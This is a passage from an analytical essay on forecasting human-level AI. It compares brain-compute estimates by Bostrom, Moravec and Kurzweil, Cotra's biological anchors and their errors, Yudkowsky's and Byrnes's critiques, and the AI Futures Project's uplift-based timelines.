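| Doubles every year | 2 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Effective compute, 2020s | 10.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The first two rows are the rates that Bostrom used in 1997. Growth is now faster, so a thousandfold reduction moves the forecast three to six years earlier instead of ten to fifteen. At the rate in the last row, the difference between R = 20 and R = 1,000 shifts the forecast by only about twenty months.

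The formula only gives the date when the hardware becomes affordable. Human-level AI also requires someone to know how to build it, so it arrives when the later of these two conditions is met. If the knowledge comes after the hardware, a smaller hardware requirement doesn't change the arrival date.

### The dates that Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil gave

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about six doublings of that speed, and reaching 10¹⁷ would take about sixteen.

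| Requirement | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, with the reduction | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10¹⁷, without it | 2014 | 2022 | 2015–2024 |

His dates are up to two years later than his inputs imply, presumably because of rounding. Based on those dates, the smaller hardware requirement moves the forecast 11 to 16 years earlier.

But he also guessed that neuroscientists would not know enough to build either machine until about 2012. On that guess, a redesigned brain would have had to wait for knowledge until 2012, and a direct copy would have had to wait for hardware until 2015–2024. The reduction then brings human-level AI forward by only 3 to 12 years. (Bostrom also allowed up to ten years for ordinary AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the best supercomputers. With the full delay, hardware is the limit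 again in both cases.)

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, which was then his estimate of the brain's computing power. By 1998 he had raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

Kurzweil assumed the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that in 2023 and forecast human-level AI for 2029. The two forecasts still fall in the same decade because Kurzweil also assumed faster growth in computing power. Starting from a 1997 personal computer, which managed about 100 MIPS, computing power would have to double every 11 months to meet Kurzweil's 2023 date and every 14 to 19 months to meet Moravec's.

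Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs nearly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy more than 200 times as much computing power in 2023, or perhaps 20 times as much if the card's low-precision arithmetic counts.

### What Blue Gene/L tested

In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Supercomputer speeds had doubled about every 13 months since 1997, close to the faster of the two rates he had assumed. He also reported that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

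The test of Moravec's 1988 forecast came even sooner. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) says he nearly got the hardware right, and that supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2008. That date looks too late, since Bostrom's first postscript says IBM was due to deliver a machine of that speed to an American laboratory in 2000. At the high end of the range, the Summit supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, well inside Bostrom's window for a direct copy, and human-level AI didn't follow promptly then either.

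These failures refute the idea that human-level AI appears more or less automatically once the fastest computers match the brain, and they count against the guess that neuroscience would be ready by 2012. They do not refute the claim that 10¹⁴ operations per second would be enough with the right software, because nobody had that software to try. Amazon's Ergo, a 2026 language model, needs about 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens a second. Blue Gene/L, a 2005 supercomputer, performed nearly fifty times that, so it had enough arithmetic speed to run a model that does professional work.

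Blue Gene/L could not have trained a system as capable as Ergo in any reasonable time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was much weaker than Ergo, and training it took about 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken Blue Gene/L twelve years at full speed. The forecasts of the 1990s covered the compute needed to run such a system, but the scarce resource turned out to be the compute needed to train it.

Bostrom never treated the hardware dates as forecasts of when AI would arrive. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

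### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report to try to fix this. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford it. The estimates still started from biology, so she called them biological anchors.

The simplest is the lifetime anchor. A person becomes a competent adult by running a brain for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that comes to

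10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI companies passed this level by 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, over a hundred times the lifetime anchor. If the largest runs have kept growing 3.6-fold a year since, they now use around 10²⁷ FLOP. The lesson is similar to that of Blue Gene/L. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would have been affordable years ago, but nobody knew how to make one.

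Cotra gave more weight to anchors based on how artificial networks learn. She estimated how many parameters a brain-sized network would have, and then how many training examples a network of that size would need. The total is roughly

running compute × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the horizon, meaning how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, but learning to manage a project might take weeks per attempt. Yudkowsky's essay puts the number of training rounds at 10¹³. If each round uses one example and the network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one-second examples need 10²⁸ FLOP in total. Examples that last a week need 6 × 10³³, and examples that last a year need 3 × 10³⁵. (Cotra's own calculation is more careful, and assumes that a machine would need about ten times the brain's running compute.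 That is R = 0.1, the opposite of Moravec's view.)

The evolution anchor, the highest of the estimates, adds up all the computation that nervous systems performed over our evolutionary history. The total is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it done by tiny worms.

Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average and compared it with her projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

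A reduction in running compute affects these anchors very differently. Under the lifetime anchor, a machine that needs a thousandth of the running compute also needs a thousandth of the training compute, provided it still learns as fast as a person. Under the network anchors, training compute can fall further, because a smaller network also needs fewer examples. If the number of examples falls in proportion to network size, training compute falls by a factor of R², which here is a million.

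The training requirement doesn't fall at all if engineers get the compact network by training a large one and then shrinking it, as with Frankle and Carbin's "winning tickets". With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, R = 1,000 could therefore bring the first human-level system forward by between zero and 5.8 years.

### Twenty, or several hundred million

Byrnes notes that these ways of estimating training give very different results. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer then uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy says the corresponding ratio for human-level AI might be several hundred million, a figure Byrnes takes to be an extrapolation from language models.

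For a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a ratio of 20 gives a training requirement of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and a ratio of 300 million gives about 10³¹. At 10.7-fold annual growth, closing that gap takes seven years. A thousandfold reduction in the hardware requirement saves less than half that time, so uncertainty about the ratio affects the forecast more than uncertainty about R.

Current models seem to fall in between. One that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s used as much compute in training as it would use in about 300,000 years of running. But this figure depends on how many tokens per second count as normal speed, and these models don't yet do everything a person can.

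Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap but attributes it mostly to different algorithms. He mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that evolution produced a large brain with far too little training. A network that size would ideally train for millions of years, but our ancestors would have died of other causes long before then. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain stores much less than its size suggests, and that the cortex learns too differently from a language model for the same scaling rules to apply.

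If Shulman is right, the brain's size partly makes up for limited practice. An engineer with plenty of data could then train a smaller network for longer, which would greatly reduce the compute needed to run it but reduce training compute little or not at all.

### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

By 2026 Cotra's median of 2052 looked much too late. Scott Alexander investigated why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with Cotra's growth rates and those in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson.

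Cotra was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall, but she didn't account for companies also making training runs longer. Her biggest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. They became about 200 per cent more efficient, so reaching the same performance took a third as much computation as the year before. With all these factors combined, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had predicted.

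Her figure for algorithms came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. That adjustment explains only about a third of the error (on a logarithmic scale), since halving every 16 months still means efficiency grows by only about 70 per cent a year. Alexander says that matching AlexNet was also an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that progress at the frontier was faster.

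A simplified version of the forecast shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance that AI had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, this takes

ln 10¹² / ln 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or ln 10¹² / ln 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

So the growth rate alone moves the date from about 2042 to 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. Crox's more careful version, which puts Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, gives 2030.

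By comparison, dividing the requirement by 1,000 brings the forecast forward by 5.4 years at Cotra's rate and 2.9 at the observed one. In 2020, her figure of 30 per cent a year for algorithms therefore deserved more scrutiny than brain redundancy did. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist nearly made this point at the time. He complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned her thinly researched figure for algorithms almost as an aside.

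### Counting the same saving twice

Dividing Cotra's requirement by 1,000 for redundancy and also letting effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year probably counts much of the saving twice.

Of the 10.7, a factor of 3.6 is physical computing power and a factor of 3.0 is better algorithms. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the growth in effective compute that Cotra had expected.) A better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations, and so does a redesigned brain circuit. Anyone who uses the full 10.7 has already assumed that the requirement falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, algorithms produce a thousandfold saving in

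ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years,

which is about the time between Cotra's report and the end of 2026. Sparse activation is an example of the overlap. A forecaster could describe it as a trick that brains use or as progress in algorithms, but it reduces the computation only once.

There are two consistent ways to do the sum. A forecaster can treat R as the whole saving from better design and use only the growth in physical compute, in which case R = 1,000 is worth 5.4 years. Or they can use 10.7 and leave R out. The figure of 2.9 years is right only for a saving that comes on top of the usual progress, such as a sudden discovery about the cortex that the trend would not have produced. (The overlap isn't complete, because Epoch's figure measures savings in training while R is about running.)

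### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is extremely wasteful, but he still thinks forecasters should ignore estimates based on it. In an essay made up of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain doesn't help with the other two, because it only shows how much computation evolution needed with very different methods.

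Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing operations to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations seems more sensible only because we know so little about how brains or future AIs use them.

The analogy is a good argument against Moravec's 2010 date. Twenty watts is enough with the right hardware, and 10¹⁴ operations per second may be enough with the right software, but we can't infer from either figure when anyone will find the right design. The analogy is a weaker argument against Cotra, because extra computation can make up for missing knowledge, while extra electricity alone can't. Much of the progress since 2020 came from training similar networks with far more computation.

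Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's treatment of algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years, then the methods of 2006, from before the deep-learning boom, should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He found that absurd. Later data support his suspicion that the number was too low, since threefold progress every year for those 15 years would give a factor of 14 million. The data give less support to his claim that no single rate could capture what researchers discover. He picked mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that might upset the forecast, though he doubted it would go anywhere. It is now standard in the largest open-weight models, and it fitted the existing trend.

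In his 2026 review, Alexander credits Cotra for betting that progress would be smooth and measurable. He sees no shift since then as large as the one he thinks Yudkowsky was predicting. But he accepts Yudkowsky's broader reasoning that either deep learning would pay off early or people would find something better before the 2050s. Alexander also points out that the highest and lowest of the stranger anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

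One critic replied that offsetting errors are no defence of a forecast. If an economist's forecast gave a 10 per cent chance to the Second Coming and another 10 per cent to generous aliens, nobody would trust the rest of it just because the two cancelled out. The same critic thinks a real shift happened around 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, by his estimate, while earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Another commenter answered that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gave progress a one-time boost without changing the long-run trend.

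A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had pushed estimates like Cotra's towards later dates, but admitted that this is hard to test.

On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky seems right that figures for the brain did little to determine the date. Moving the requirement up or down by a factor of 1,000 changes the simplified forecast by three years, and the anchors span more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Alexander seems right that measured growth rates were informative. But his case for the corrected model depends partly on its agreement with other current forecasts, and nobody can yet check whether 2030 is correct.

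### What if the efficient design comes later?

In 2025 Byrnes argued that language models will never be able to do things like found a company and run it without help. He expects human-level AI to come instead from a learning algorithm more like the cortex's, which he thinks someone will eventually discover. He points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design that has hardly changed since prehistoric times, and he takes this as evidence that the core of intelligence is fairly simple.

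He guesses that such an AI would need about one gaming card, even to learn from scratch, and a thousandth of the training compute that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which finished training that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running a thousandth of that would take nearly eight years on one RTX 4090, or about three days on a thousand of them if they could share the work perfectly.

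If Byrnes is right, the formula for the date shift does not apply. Enough hardware already exists, so the date depends entirely on when someone makes the discovery, and a larger R would not bring it forward. The saving would affect how fast AI improves after the discovery. Byrnes expects AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, because the world's data centres could run enormous numbers of these systems at once.

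Readers raised several objections. One doubted that the discovery is near, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. If language models stall, this reader sees no strong reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Another noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. (This could also mean that all of these designs share a weakness that the cortex avoids.)

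A third reader thought cheap hardware might speed up the discovery after all. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which this reader estimated to be roughly the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Once many small teams can afford experiments of that size, someone is more likely to stumble on a better method. The reader didn't think this alone justified more than about a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years.

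### Forecasts that leave the brain out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but estimates how much of it AI needs by measuring what current systems can do and extrapolating, rather than by using the brain. Its main milestone for much of 2026 was the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

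The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

These versions relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One is the leading AI company's revenue, which they extrapolate to a level they guess would go with full automation of coding. They prefer the other measure, uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

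Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

giving a date around May 2028. A reduction factor for the brain appears nowhere in this calculation. If researchers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations, the savings show up in the measured trend.

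In November the group revised its forecast dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance.

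Lifland and colleagues all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though one relies on employees' own reports of how much AI helps, which they warn may be too optimistic.

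Their method avoids guessing R, but it depends heavily on a few recent measurements, as the size of the November revision shows. If their estimate is right, R also matters less. Suppose AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, raising it from 3.0-fold a year to 3.0^1.7, or about 6.5-fold. With physical compute still growing 3.6-fold, effective compute grows about 23-fold a year, and an additional thousandfold reduction in the hardware requirement moves the forecast just over two years earlier.
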